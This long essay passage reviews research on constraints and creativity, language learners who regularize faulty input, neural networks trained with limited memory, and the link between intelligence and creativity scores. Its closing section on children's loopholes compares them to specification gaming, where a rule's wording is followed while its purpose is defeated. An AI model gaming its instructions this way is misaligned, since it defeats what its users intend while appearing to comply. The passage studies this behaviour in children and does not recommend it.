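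In *Creativity and Constraints*, Haught and Johnson-Laird use "constraint" to mean almost the opposite of limited input. They asked people to write sentences about things shown either as line drawings or as nouns, and the drawings led to more creative sentences. They call the drawings more constraining because a drawing gives more information than a noun, so this result is not evidence that people become more creative when they have less information.

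### Toys from five shapes and rhymes about frogs

Moreau and Dahl (2005) ran the best-known experiments on constraint and creativity, reported in *Designing the Solution*. According to the management professor George Newman in *Thinking inside the box*, they asked college students to design children's toys from basic shapes such as handles, spheres and pyramids. The freest group could use any shapes or none, while the most constrained group had to use all five of the shapes randomly selected for them.

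Toy industry experts then rated how well each toy might sell, and the most constrained group's toys got the highest average ratings. This may be because, according to their written logs, those students started with the shapes and asked what could include all five, rather than starting with a common toy.

Moreau and Dahl found that constraints encouraged creative thinking only when people weren't also very short of time.

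They describe the limits on shapes as input constraints, but Acar and colleagues count the experiment as a study of output constraints. Both descriptions are partly right. A student who had only five shapes but could leave some out would face only an input constraint. Requiring all five also constrains the output, because a toy made with four of them counts as a failure. The condition that did best combined both constraints, so we can't tell whether having fewer materials was what helped.

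The psychologist Ronald Finke and colleagues had people combine simple forms, such as cylinders and hooks, into new objects, and the results improved when the object had to be a useful tool. Short (2008) later reported a similar effect in *Exploring creativity in physical interface design*, which used a toolkit for building physical controls. Giving people a starting form and constraining both the form and the category of object increased originality without changing practicality.

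Haught-Tromp (2016), in *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis*, tested constraint on a simpler task. The title refers to a children's book that Dr. Seuss wrote with only 50 different words, after a challenge from his publisher. Sixty-four students wrote two-line rhymes for greeting cards, with messages such as "Happy birthday" and "I am sorry". In one part of the experiment, each rhyme had to include a given noun, such as "frog", "vest" or "harp". In the other part, the students could choose all their own words. Half of the students did the part with required nouns first.

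Three judges who didn't know the hypothesis rated the rhymes from 1 to 10 for creativity. After Haught-Tromp excluded five students, rhymes with a required noun averaged 5.18 and free rhymes 4.29. The difference is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large, although even the rhymes with a required noun averaged only near the middle of the scale.

| When the students wrote the rhymes | Required noun | No required noun |
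|---|---|---|
| First half | 5.23 | 3.83 |
| Second half | 5.14 | 4.80 |

The overall average understates the effect because students wrote much better free rhymes after practising with nouns. In the first half, before any practice, the gap was 1.4 points.

The judges may have been giving the students credit for the experimenter's contribution. A card that says "I love you" with a harp in it is unusual because Haught-Tromp chose the harp.

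A second experiment partly answers this objection. In it, 48 students wrote down the first four concrete nouns that came to mind and then had to use them. Rhymes with these nouns averaged 5.13 and free rhymes 4.36, nearly as large a difference as before. The free rhymes in the second half of each experiment answer the objection better, because they had no required nouns. One student who had never had to use a noun wrote a "Feel better" card that offered to send a letter. Another, who had already written the rhymes with required nouns, compared the patient to "a mouse with 1,000 lbs. of cheddar".

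These are also constraints on output, since the students kept their whole vocabulary and only had to include one particular word. Haught-Tromp points out that other kinds of constraint have reduced creativity in experiments, especially those that feel like social control, such as being watched or expecting to be judged.

### Does thinking about scarcity make people inventive?

Ravi Mehta and Meng Zhu tried to create a sense of scarcity without taking anything away. Their *Creating When You Have Less* (2016) reports six experiments, and Zipkin's *The Bootstrappers' Advantage* (2016) describes two of them. In one, 95 students were split into three groups: one wrote about growing up with scarce resources, one wrote about growing up with abundant resources, and one was a control. All the students then built toys from the same kind of building blocks. Fifteen judges rated the scarcity group's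 toys as more original than the other groups' toys and about as useful.

In the other experiment, 56 students had two minutes to think of uses for a brick. The scarcity group's ideas again got higher ratings for novelty. According to a University of Illinois news release, the control group performed like the abundance group, which Mehta attributed to abundance being normal in the United States.

The magazine article *The Science Of Why Scarcity Makes Us More Creative* (2015) went further and concluded that people require this kind of challenge. It also describes another of the six experiments, which used a classic puzzle. People see a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the candle to a wall so that it doesn't drip on the table or floor. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and use it as a shelf. Many people miss this because they see the box only as a container,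 a habit called functional fixedness.

The candle experiment did not replicate. FORRT's *Creating When You Have Less*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt, with 319 participants. The scarcity group solved the puzzle 27% of the time and the abundance group 29%.

That failure doesn't directly refute the toy and brick experiments, which measured originality rather than success on a puzzle with a known answer. But those experiments were small. If the 56 students were divided equally, each group had about 19 people, and a comparison of two groups that size has a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. It would be surprising if a few minutes of writing about childhood had an effect that large.

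The replication was part of a larger project, described in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers conducted online replications of 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity. They published their methods in advance and used 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Only four attempts produced statistically significant results, and three of those concerned the effect of financial constraints on financial or consumer decisions. In a 2022 correction, the team withdrew one of the unsuccessful attempts because its materials differed from the original study's. They also acknowledged that two of the 20 original results had not been significant.

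This success rate is low even by the standards of social science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated tests of 274 published claims and confirmed 55% of them. The scarcity audit's online format may have weakened some effects, and the audit barely tested real poverty. Still, the experiments by Mehta and Zhu are now weak evidence that a feeling of scarcity makes people more inventive.

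### The average across 111 studies

*(Re)thinking outside the box* (Damadzic, Winchester and colleagues, 2022) combined 111 published and unpublished studies of constraints and creativity, and found a significant positive relationship overall. This is the broadest evidence that constraints can help. Including unpublished studies reduces the risk that journals skewed the result by rejecting disappointing findings.

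"Significant" means that an average this far from zero would be unlikely if constraints made no difference, not that the benefit is large. The gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations in the rhyming experiment is also a poor guide to the effect of a typical constraint, because that experiment used one short task and a constraint chosen to make the task easier to begin.

A positive average also doesn't directly support claim A. Damadzic and colleagues define constraints broadly, as barriers or limitations, so the average could be positive even if being required to use certain nouns helps creativity and lacking materials has no effect. O'Donnell and colleagues object to meta-analysis more generally, arguing that the average effect of dissimilar studies doesn't answer any question people have. That is too harsh if the question is whether constraints always stifle creativity, since a positive average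 is good evidence that they don't. But the objection does apply when someone is deciding whether to cut a design team's budget, because that decision requires evidence about budgets in particular.

### A different search or a smaller space

A constraint could improve results without changing how people search. Suppose someone picks at random from 100 possible rhymes, ten of which are good, so the chance of picking a good one is 10%. If a required noun rules out 80 rhymes, only two of them good, then eight of the remaining 20 are good and the chance rises to 40%, even though the person still picks at random. If the noun had ruled out good and bad rhymes in equal proportion, the chance would have stayed at 10%.

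Alternatively, the constraint could change how people search for ideas. For example, they might learn to start with a concrete object and build a rhyme around it.

Removing the constraint separates these explanations, because it makes all 100 rhymes available again. Any benefit from a smaller space should then disappear, but a better way of searching can remain. In Haught-Tromp's first experiment, free rhymes scored 4.80 after practice with nouns and 3.83 without it. In the second, the difference was smaller but in the same direction, 4.60 against 4.14. The students had evidently learned a different way to search. Ordinary practice is a less likely explanation, because in the first experiment the rhymes with required nouns were no better in the second half than in the first half.

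Having fewer options may still have contributed while the constraint was in force. Haught-Tromp suggests that people can think more deeply about each option when they have fewer to consider. The toy experiment can't separate the explanations either. The students' logs show that they searched differently, but the rule also eliminated every toy that lacked one of the five shapes.

Mehta and Zhu had participants write about scarcity without taking away any of their options, so the experiment could in principle have isolated a change in how people search for solutions. The failed replication removes some of the best potential evidence for such a change.

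Scarcity can also change the problem people have to solve. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* gives the example of ordering in a restaurant on a tight budget, which requires adding up prices that a richer diner can ignore. In an eye-tracking study it discusses, people who were randomly given a small budget spent more of their time looking at the prices on a menu. They may have done this only because they needed to add up the prices, without having any special scarcity mindset.

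Acar and colleagues suggest that if constraints do improve search, they may help poor searchers most, although the paper cites no direct test. This would be a problem for claim B, because a large improvement under constraint would then be a sign that someone had been searching badly before.

The rhyming experiment raises another difficulty for claim B. The same students wrote better rhymes when a noun was required, but they can't have become more intelligent between cards. Judging their intelligence from the rhymes would therefore be misleading, because the instructions affected the quality. None of these experiments shows that constraint increases general ability, and the longest-lasting benefit continued for only a few more rhymes in the same session.

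### Hungry guppies and well-fed hyenas

Animal researchers have their own version of the argument, in which necessity competes with opportunity and spare time as the mother of invention.

In *Foraging Innovation in the Guppy* (1999), Kevin Laland and Simon Reader tested whether need drives innovation by giving small groups of guppies mazes they had to explore to find food. Hungry fish were more likely to find it first than well-fed fish, females more likely than males, and small fish more likely than large ones. Laland and Reader attributed these differences mainly to motivation. In related work from the same year, they found that male guppies that competed poorly for food were more likely to innovate, but found no such relationship in females.

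This is experimental evidence that need can lead to innovation, but hunger gave the fish more reason to look for food without constraining their inputs. The hungry fish had the same senses and the same maze as the others. They may also have explored more, in which case they could have found the food first by making more attempts, without being more inventive on each one. To separate effort from inventiveness, researchers would have to compare how often hungry and other fish succeeded for the same amount of exploration.

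Hyenas provide some evidence for the rival view that security leaves animals free to explore. In a study published in 2013, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave wild and captive spotted hyenas the same puzzle box. The captive hyenas, which had regular meals, opened it more often. They were also less afraid of it and tried a wider variety of actions at first. But captive hyenas are also more used to man-made objects, which could explain the result even if food and spare time had no effect.

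Kathelijne Koops, Elisabetta Visalberghi and Carel van Schaik reviewed tool use by wild chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys in *The Ecology of Primate Material Culture* (2014). They concluded that the main driver was not necessity but opportunity, meaning how often animals come across the things that make a tool useful, such as hard nuts and suitable stones. On this evidence, more materials lead to more tool use, the opposite of what claim A predicts for materials. But most of the evidence comes from comparing wild populations and seasons, which differ in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of materials as cleanly as the guppy experiment isolated the effect of hunger.

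## Language learners with poor or partial input

Children learning a language fit the claim better than hungry guppies or students writing rhymes do. They remember less than adults, and some see or hear only a faulty version of a language, or no language at all. Yet the language they produce can be more orderly than the one they learned from.

### Deaf children without a fluent model

In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) studied a deaf boy they called Simon, who was learning American Sign Language (ASL). His only source of ASL was his parents, who were also deaf but had both learned it after the age of 15. Many ASL signs combine smaller meaningful parts, such as a handshape for the kind of object that is moving. His parents used these parts inconsistently, and nothing in the context predicted when they would make a mistake. When Simon took a test of these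 parts at seven, he did much better than his parents. On most of the parts, he did as well as eight children whose parents were native signers.

Simon took the forms his parents used most often and used them nearly all the time. Because his parents were right more often than not, this usually gave him correct ASL. But their usual handshape for vehicles was nonstandard, and he used that consistently too. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) explain in *Getting it right by getting it wrong* that this mistake is evidence that he wasn't learning ASL from somebody else.

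Adopting the most frequent form in the input corrects scattered errors but makes a common error permanent. Simon had found a general rule for using each form, but he had no way to check whether the form was correct.

Other deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, so they have no language to repair. They often develop their own gesture systems, called homesign. The psychologists Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander found that these children put their gestures in a regular order that their mothers' gestures lacked. In 1998 they compared four deaf children in the United States with four in Taiwan and found similar structures in both groups.

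Children invent homesign in a way that Simon did not invent his signing. The lack of input clearly contributed, since a child with a usable language doesn't need homesign. But homesign is rudimentary compared with a full language. These cases show what children can create without a model, but they don't suggest that lacking one makes children more creative.

Events in Nicaragua suggest that better input helps language learners. In 1977 a school in Managua brought together about 50 deaf children. By 1983, more than 400 were attending that school and a second one. The first pupils developed a shared way of signing, and younger children learned it from them.

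*Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2005) cites research by Ann Senghas and Marie Coppola on Nicaraguan signers. Older signers used space for grammatical purposes inconsistently, and young children who learned from them expanded the system. In 2004, Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Asli Özyürek reported another change, in how signers described something rolling downhill. The oldest signers often showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Later cohorts more often used two signs, one after the other.

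The first Nicaraguan cohort had the poorest input, but the language kept developing as later cohorts received a fuller model. If poorer input always led to more invention, we'd expect the opposite. But nobody has detailed records of what each child saw and then produced, so we can't trace the changes as closely as we can for Simon.

### Why a small memory might help

Newport (1990), in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning*, reviewed studies of people who had started learning a language at different ages. The later they started, the less proficient they eventually became. The decline was roughly linear through childhood and levelled off in adulthood. One possible explanation is that people have a special capacity for language that fades with age. Newport gave more attention to the possibility, which she called "less is more", that language learning gets worse because other mental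 abilities, such as memory, get better.

Suppose a signed verb has three parts, and the event it describes has three features. If any of the seven combinations of parts could express any of the seven combinations of features, there are 49 possible pairings. An adult who remembers the whole sign and the whole event has to choose among all 49 or memorise the verb as a single unit. A child who remembers one part and one feature has only one pairing to store. That pairing will often be wrong, but over many examples the right pairings should recur more often than the wrong ones. The child then learns parts that can be combined into new verbs.

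This is a version of the old argument that limits force learners to generalise. It works only if a child's memory drops whole parts and keeps others intact, because a memory that blurred everything equally wouldn't help. The decline in language learning with age can't confirm it, since children and adults differ in many ways besides memory.

### Starting small or starting with everything

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, tested a similar idea on a small network that read sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. The network remembered earlier words by feeding its internal state back in as an extra input. The sentences came from a simplified, English-like language whose clauses could contain other clauses. In "the boys who the girl chases see the dog", for example, the network has to predict a singular verb after "girl" and then a plural verb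 to match "boys".

When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it never mastered the task. Other starting values and designs failed too, but he then found two methods that worked.

In the first, he trained the network on 10,000 simple sentences, then on mixtures with a growing share of complex sentences, and finally on complex sentences alone.

In the second method, the network received the full language throughout, but Elman limited its memory. At first he erased the memory after every three or four words. He gradually lengthened the interval to six or seven words, then stopped erasing the memory. The first stage took 12 passes through the sentences, compared with five in the other method, but the final network did just as well.

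Elman explains that the short memory worked as a filter. The network couldn't process long sentences, so it could learn only from short sentences and fragments. These were enough to teach it to distinguish nouns from verbs, singular from plural, and verbs that need an object from those that don't. When its memory grew, it could use those distinctions to process longer sentences. Without the filter, it learned a rough solution that was right fairly often, but it never learned the real structure.

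The successful network started with a limited memory but had its full memory by the end. The experiment is therefore about the order in which a learner gains capacity, and it doesn't suggest that a permanently small memory helps.

Elman also describes a case where partial input can keep a network from learning the right rule. The network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two bits is 1. If it doesn't see the case where both bits are 1 until late in training, it typically learns to answer "yes" when at least one bit is 1. This shortcut fits every case it has seen, but the network usually can't unlearn it when the missing case appears.

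In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) found no benefit from starting with simple sentences in any of six versions of a grammar much like Elman's. Most versions also restricted which words could go together based on their meaning. For instance, only people could walk something else, and it had to be a dog. They trained 240 networks, half on simple sentences first and half on mostly complex sentences throughout. Starting with simple sentences was especially harmful in the version most like Elman's.

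According to Rohde and Plaut, these networks naturally learn links between neighbouring words before longer ones, so they don't need simplified input. In English, the words inside a clause also carry information about the noun it describes, which helps a network connect that noun to a verb much later in the sentence. Training on simple sentences first can teach the network inefficient habits that it later has to unlearn.

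They did manage to construct one case where starting small helped. Every sentence was complex, and the inner clauses gave no information about the main clause, not even whether its subject was singular or plural. The average error was 0.064 when training started with simple sentences and 0.105 when it didn't.

Rohde and Plaut also tried training settings close to Elman's, including much smaller starting weights. Networks that started with the full language still did better, with an error of 0.088 compared with 0.107 for those that started small. But both errors were more than 20 times the 0.0042 that networks reached with Rohde and Plaut's own settings on a nearly identical grammar. Elman's network may therefore have failed on the full language because of how he trained it rather than because it had too much memory. That doesn't explain why he found a benefit from starting small and Rohde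 and Plaut didn't.

They tested gradual memory growth only in preliminary runs, which also showed no benefit. Their longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), again found no general need to start small. Overall, the simulations weakly support the "less is more" hypothesis.

### Making an irregular language regular

Experiments on people can test directly whether poor input leads learners to create order. Hudson Kam and Newport taught 40 adults a language of 51 invented words by showing them videos with spoken descriptions. The grammar was regular except for the determiners, small words like "the". Depending on the group, determiners followed nouns 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the time, and nothing predicted when they would be missing. When the adults made their own sentences, they used determiners about as often as they had heard them.

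In the later experiments, Hudson Kam and Newport still put the correct determiner after the noun 60% of the time, but for most groups they used other determiners at random the rest of the time. Adults whose language had 16 of these rare determiners used the correct one almost 90% of the time.

To check whether the rare words were too rare to learn, the researchers taught another group of adults a language with equally rare determiners, but each one always went with a particular noun. Those adults reproduced the determiners fairly accurately, so the adults in the messy condition had made the language more regular because its variation was unpredictable as well as complex.

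This is good evidence for a modest version of claim A. The researchers degraded only one part of the input, and the learners produced a regularity that nobody had taught them. It isn't much of an invention, though, because the adults relied on the best cue they had, like the learner that could read only one bit and chose the most reliable one.

Children did this with much simpler irregularities. Hudson Kam and Newport taught a smaller language to children aged five to seven and to a few adults. The table shows how those who heard an inconsistent language used determiners, with one exception allowed per person.

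| Use of determiners | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Always the main one | 8 | 0 |
| Never any | 8 | 2 |
| Some other consistent pattern | 3 | 0 |
| No consistent pattern | 3 | 10 |

The difference is large, but the study was small. Some of the results match those in the 2005 paper exactly, so the two papers probably share participants and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes children as producing inconsistent forms more consistently than they hear them.

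Leaving out every determiner makes a language regular by removing part of it. The vocabulary lessons may have encouraged this by presenting nouns on their own. In one group, determiners followed 60% of the nouns in sentences but only 35% of all the nouns the children heard. The children who dropped determiners may have been following the more common pattern in their input, as Simon did.

A few children were more inventive. One heard the rare words "meg" and "te", apparently blended them into "me", and used it only in sentences with an object. Another used determiners with objects but never with subjects, and nothing in the input suggested either rule.

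But children also changed the language when the input was consistent. When every noun in the input sentences had its determiner, all four adults always used it, but only four of the eight children did. Two of the others never used it, one used it only in sentences with an object, and one used it inconsistently. Poor input therefore can't fully explain the children's regular patterns.

Hudson Kam and Newport suggest that children have trouble recalling rare or inconsistent forms, so common forms replace them. The adults' results fit this explanation, since a messy enough language seems to have been too much for them to remember too. But when adults made up rules, they tied particular determiners to particular nouns, whereas the children's rules covered whole types of sentence or noun, and a difference in memory alone may not explain that. A more direct test would reduce adults' available memory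 while they learn, but Hudson Kam and Newport describe the existing evidence of this kind as only suggestive.

### Passing a language down a chain

To persist, a language also has to be learned by one person after another. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory*, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith (2008) had adults learn invented words for 27 pictures of coloured shapes in motion. Each person studied only about half of the pictures and then had to name all of them. Their answers became the language that the next person studied, in chains of ten people.

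In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn because they lost words. In one chain, people ended up using the same word for everything that moved horizontally, whatever its shape or colour. A learner could easily name a picture they had never seen, but a listener couldn't tell which picture the learner meant. The only pressure on the languages was that the next person had to reproduce them, and adapting to it made them less useful for communication.

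In the second experiment, the researchers filtered each learner's language before teaching it to the next. If someone had used one word for several pictures, only one of those pictures kept its word in the next person's training set. The languages stayed more varied and developed a structure in which one part of a word stood for colour, another for shape and another for motion. A learner who knew the parts could name an unseen picture, and a listener could tell which one it was.

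The limit on what each person saw was therefore not enough to produce this structure. Without the filter, the chains produced a simpler solution that conveyed less meaning. Both experiments had the limit, so comparing them shows only the filter's effect. To find out whether the limit was necessary, we'd need a filtered chain in which everyone studied all 27 pictures.

The learners in these chains were trying to remember the words, not design a grammar, and the structure built up from their mistakes and guesses. That structure is a general rule and arguably an invention, but no single learner invented it, so we can infer little from it about how intelligent any of them were.

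### When children outdo adults

Adults outperform six-year-olds on almost any measure of general ability, yet the children were much more likely to turn irregular input into a regular language. If doing so counts as a workaround, this is evidence against claim B.

However, it isn't clear that the children did better. If the goal was to learn the language as it was spoken, the adults were more accurate. They also learned more easily. Seven of the 40 children who started the 2009 study learned too little to complete it, while all 16 adults finished.

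For other goals, the children's approach is better. In a classic experiment, people guess which of two lights will flash next. If light A flashes 70% of the time at random, adults usually learn to guess A about 70% of the time, which makes them right on 58% of trials. Someone who always guessed A would be right on 70%. Young children are more likely than adults to guess the common light more often than it flashes, so they can score higher. But they may use this strategy because it is simpler and easier for them, not because they have worked out that it is better.

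Simon learned more regular ASL from his parents' faulty signing than they had learned themselves. This looks like the kind of efficiency that Chollet calls intelligence, but Chollet's definition covers a range of tasks, and Simon's advantage was in one language that he had started learning much younger than they did.

If the "less is more" hypothesis is right, a better memory makes people more capable in general but less likely to make a language regular. That would be a serious problem for claim B, but comparing children with adults can't show that memory is the cause, because the two groups differ in many other ways. A better test would be to measure intelligence and memory in children of the same age, then teach them the same irregular language.

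## Whether creativity scores rise with intelligence in people, animals and AI models

Claim B is that more able learners find more workarounds, or better ones. Psychologists usually give a large group of people both an intelligence test and a creativity test, then check whether the same people do well on both. On average they do, but the link is weak, and it is doubtful whether the usual creativity tests measure anything like the ability to find workarounds.

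### What the tests measure

The most common creativity test is the Alternate Uses Task, in which people list as many uses as they can for an everyday object, such as a shoe or a plastic bottle. The simplest score is fluency, the number of answers. Researchers can also score originality, by having judges rate the answers or by measuring how rare each one is. *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested 568 Chinese children on similar tasks. An answer earned two points for originality if its frequency was below 5%, and one if it was between 5% and 10%.

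This scoring favours long lists, because a child who writes more answers is more likely to give a rare one. Fluency and originality scores correlated at 0.83 in this sample, so they ranked the children in much the same order.

Intelligence tests vary more. In Raven's matrices, people choose the missing piece of a pattern, which tests reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Other tests cover vocabulary and general knowledge, or combine many kinds of question.

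A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship between them. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.25 means about 6% shared variance, and the other 94% comes from everything else, including luck on the day. At that correlation, if both scores follow the usual bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one with the higher intelligence score will also have the higher creativity score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

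### The average correlation

In 2005 Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies with 45,880 participants and found an average correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and divergent thinking, which means the two share about 3% of their variance. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021) found an average of 0.25 in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, which combined 849 correlations from 112 studies, covering 34,610 people.

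The increase comes from a correction for random error, which Gerwig and colleagues made and Kim didn't. Both kinds of test contain such error, and it makes the measured correlation weaker than the real one. Without the correction, studies from Kim's period averaged 0.19, and later studies averaged almost the same. The 6% figure is therefore an estimate of how much the underlying abilities share, while the raw scores share less than 4%.

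The average also hides large differences between testing methods. The correlation was 0.20 when researchers scored fluency and 0.31 when they scored originality. It also depended on whether the scoring matched what people had been told to do:

| Instruction | Scored for number of ideas | Scored for originality |
|---|---|---|
| Produce many ideas | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Be creative | 0.17 | 0.34 |

When people try to be creative and judges look for creativity, the shared variance rises to about 12%. This makes sense if intelligence helps people reject dull ideas and think of better ones more than it helps them write long lists. This result is the most favourable to claim B, which is about finding good solutions. It comes from only 12 studies with 1,790 people, though it remained when Gerwig and colleagues allowed for other differences between studies.

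Some researchers present the creativity test as a game with no time limit, so that nervousness about tests doesn't affect the scores. In the ten studies that did this, the average correlation between creativity and intelligence scores was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.27 in ordinary test conditions.

Part of the usual correlation may therefore arise because some people work quickly, stay calm or try hard on any test. But people may also try less hard in a game, which would hide a real link. Gerwig and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. The answer matters for claim B because being good at taking tests doesn't help much in finding a workaround.

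Studies of adults alone give a slightly higher figure. Serban, Kepes and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and creativity*, combined 135 samples totaling 65,829 people and found a correlation of 0.27, or 0.33 after correcting for error. Their measures of creativity included divergent thinking, personality traits and finished products.

The specific abilities most closely related to creativity were visual perception and retrieval, the ability to recall things from memory. The link with retrieval is partly due to how the terms are defined. Gerwig and colleagues explain that the standard model of intelligence includes fluency of ideas and even originality in retrieval ability, so creativity tests and retrieval tests may be measuring the same thing.

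Some estimates are much higher. Researchers can give several tests of each ability and estimate the correlation between what the intelligence tests have in common and what the creativity tests have in common. Gerwig and colleagues cite one such study that put the correlation at 0.63, which would mean 40% shared variance. But applying the method to an old study of 151 children raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.22.

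Intelligence is less strongly linked to what people have actually created. Across 30 studies, its correlation with creative achievement was only 0.16, though the link was stronger in the sciences than in the arts. An invention or a novel also takes years of work and some luck, so a low correlation isn't surprising.

### Does intelligence stop mattering above a certain level?

According to the threshold hypothesis, creativity rises with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and is unrelated to it above that. If this were true, creativity would be a sign of intelligence among most people but not among the most able.

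Researchers long tested the idea by splitting a sample at an IQ of 120 and calculating the correlation in each group. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, explain why this method tends to find a threshold even when there isn't one. If creativity rises with intelligence at the same rate for everybody, with an overall correlation of 0.25, splitting the population at 120 will give a correlation of about 0.21 in the lower group and 0.10 in the upper group. The correlation is weaker in the upper group because people there differ less in intelligence, so intelligence accounts for less of the variation in their creativity.

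The upper group is also usually small. Weiss and colleagues had two samples of about 450 people, and fewer than 50 in each scored above 120. In a group that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant, so a researcher could easily mistake a weak relationship for none. Intelligence tests also have few questions hard enough to distinguish very able people from each other.

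Weiss and colleagues list nine earlier studies. Five found a threshold, at IQs ranging from 85 to 120, and four didn't. The studies that deliberately included many gifted people found no threshold, although their samples were best suited to showing what happens at high IQs.

Weiss and colleagues then reanalysed their own two samples, one of Austrian teenagers and young adults and one of adults aged 18 to 49, without splitting either at a fixed point. They checked whether creativity scores spread out unevenly as intelligence rose, and whether the creativity tests related to each other differently at different levels of intelligence. They also used segmented regression to look for a point where the slope of the line changes. They found no threshold in either sample with any of these methods.

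They recommend abandoning the idea. That is a strong conclusion from samples with so few people above 120, which could have missed a modest change in slope. But they are right that nobody has given a good reason to expect a sudden change at 120 or any other number.

Shi and colleagues have some of the better evidence for a threshold. Using segmented regression, they found that the relationship between fluency and intelligence changed at an IQ of 109. The correlation was 0.36 below that point and 0.05 above it. The narrower range of intelligence in the upper group can't explain all of this drop, because it would have reduced the correlation only to about 0.2. However, they used the same children to find the breakpoint and to test the difference on either side of it, which exaggerates the difference because the breakpoint was chosen where the change was greatest.

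### The 2026 analysis of 9,358 students

*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026), a later, much larger study, looked for breakpoints without setting their location in advance. It analysed Raven's matrices and Alternate Uses scores from students aged 6 to 20 in a Hong Kong enrichment programme. The overall correlation was 0.12, meaning the two scores shared about 1.5% of their variance. Age predicted creativity far better, at 0.34.

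A line relating students' IQ to their number of ideas fitted no better with a bend at an IQ of 120 than with no bend. The best-fitting bend was at about 102. Students had between 11 and 12 ideas on average, and ten extra IQ points went with about one extra idea below the bend and about 0.3 of an idea above it.

Chiang and colleagues consider this strong evidence of a real change. The bend reappeared when they resampled the data, and smooth curves flattened at about the same place. But on their main measure of fit, which penalises extra complexity, the model with a bend was only slightly better than the straight line, by about two points. The average IQ in the sample was about 120, so only around a tenth of the students were below the bend. Some of those students may have joined an enrichment programme because of other talents, which could distort the slope.

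The bend also moved with age, from about 110 in children under ten to about 95 in the oldest teenagers. Chiang and colleagues cite other studies that put it at 100 in the United Arab Emirates and 128 in Russia. Because the bend moves this much, the results fit better with diminishing returns, in which extra intelligence keeps helping but by smaller amounts, than with a fixed level beyond which it stops helping. This conclusion applies only to the number of ideas, since the study didn't score originality.

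### Is intelligence necessary but not sufficient?

The psychologist J. P. Guilford thought that a high IQ was almost necessary for strong divergent thinking but didn't guarantee it. This differs from the threshold hypothesis, which is often attributed to him.

Guilford's claim predicts a triangle on a graph with intelligence along the bottom and creativity up the side. People with high intelligence can have any level of creativity, but the corner for low intelligence and high creativity should be empty. The threshold hypothesis instead predicts a line that rises and then goes flat. Guilford and a colleague found triangles for 20 of 25 verbal tasks but no bend in the line, so he accepted the triangle and rejected the threshold.

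Shi and colleagues used necessary condition analysis to test whether the corner of the graph for low intelligence and high creativity is empty. This method draws a ceiling over the points and measures the empty space above it. They found a moderate effect and concluded that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity. Weiss and colleagues object that the method does not account for sampling error and that a few unusual people can change the result.

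An ordinary correlation can also leave almost no one with both low intelligence and high creativity, even if low intelligence doesn't make high creativity impossible. Intelligence and overall creativity correlated at 0.39 among the children in Shi's study. With a straight-line relationship of that strength, only about one child in a group of 568 would be in the bottom tenth for intelligence and the top tenth for creativity, compared with about six if the two were unrelated. To show that high creativity requires intelligence, researchers would need to test many more people with low intelligence scores.

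Personality may also affect whether intelligence leads to creative work. In *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement*, Harris, Williamson and Carter (2019) studied 1,276 Americans and argued that the effect of intelligence depends on openness, a trait that includes curiosity and interest in art. Shi and colleagues found a similar dependence on openness, but only below their breakpoint. Weiss and colleagues worry that such refinements give researchers more ways to find a threshold by chance.

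### Children who find loopholes

A child who is told to stop jumping on a couch and starts jumping on another one follows the words of the instruction but defeats its purpose. This is much closer to specification gaming than listing uses for a shoe is.

That example comes from *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021), which reports a survey of 260 American parents about 425 children. The parents said 60% of the children had used loopholes. On average, those who had since stopped began at five or six, used them most at seven or eight, and stopped at nine or ten.

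If finding loopholes depended only on ability, we wouldn't expect children to stop using them just as they become more capable. But the stopping ages come from only 62 children, because a child who still uses loopholes has no stopping age. Three times as many children were still using them, so the true average age is probably higher. Older children may also be better at hiding loopholes from their parents, or may find it easier to refuse openly.

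Bridgers and colleagues think that children use loopholes when they don't want to obey but would get into too much trouble for refusing. In a second experiment, 55 adults read stories about children who obeyed, disobeyed or found a loophole. The adults expected the loophole to get the child into less trouble than disobedience and to amuse the parent more.

A later paper by the same group, *Learning Loopholes*, reports four studies with 733 participants. It includes the parent survey, so it isn't wholly independent evidence. One study asked children to invent loopholes, which separates ability from willingness. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'* reports that 140 children aged five to nine took part. They improved between five and seven, and could reliably produce loopholes by eight. In another study, four-year-olds expected a loophole to cause as much trouble as open disobedience,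 while older children expected it to cause less.

These results suggest that finding loopholes takes some skill. A child has to work out what the parent means, notice that the words also allow something else, and judge how the parent will react. Children get better at all of this at about the same age, and also at lying and understanding sarcasm.

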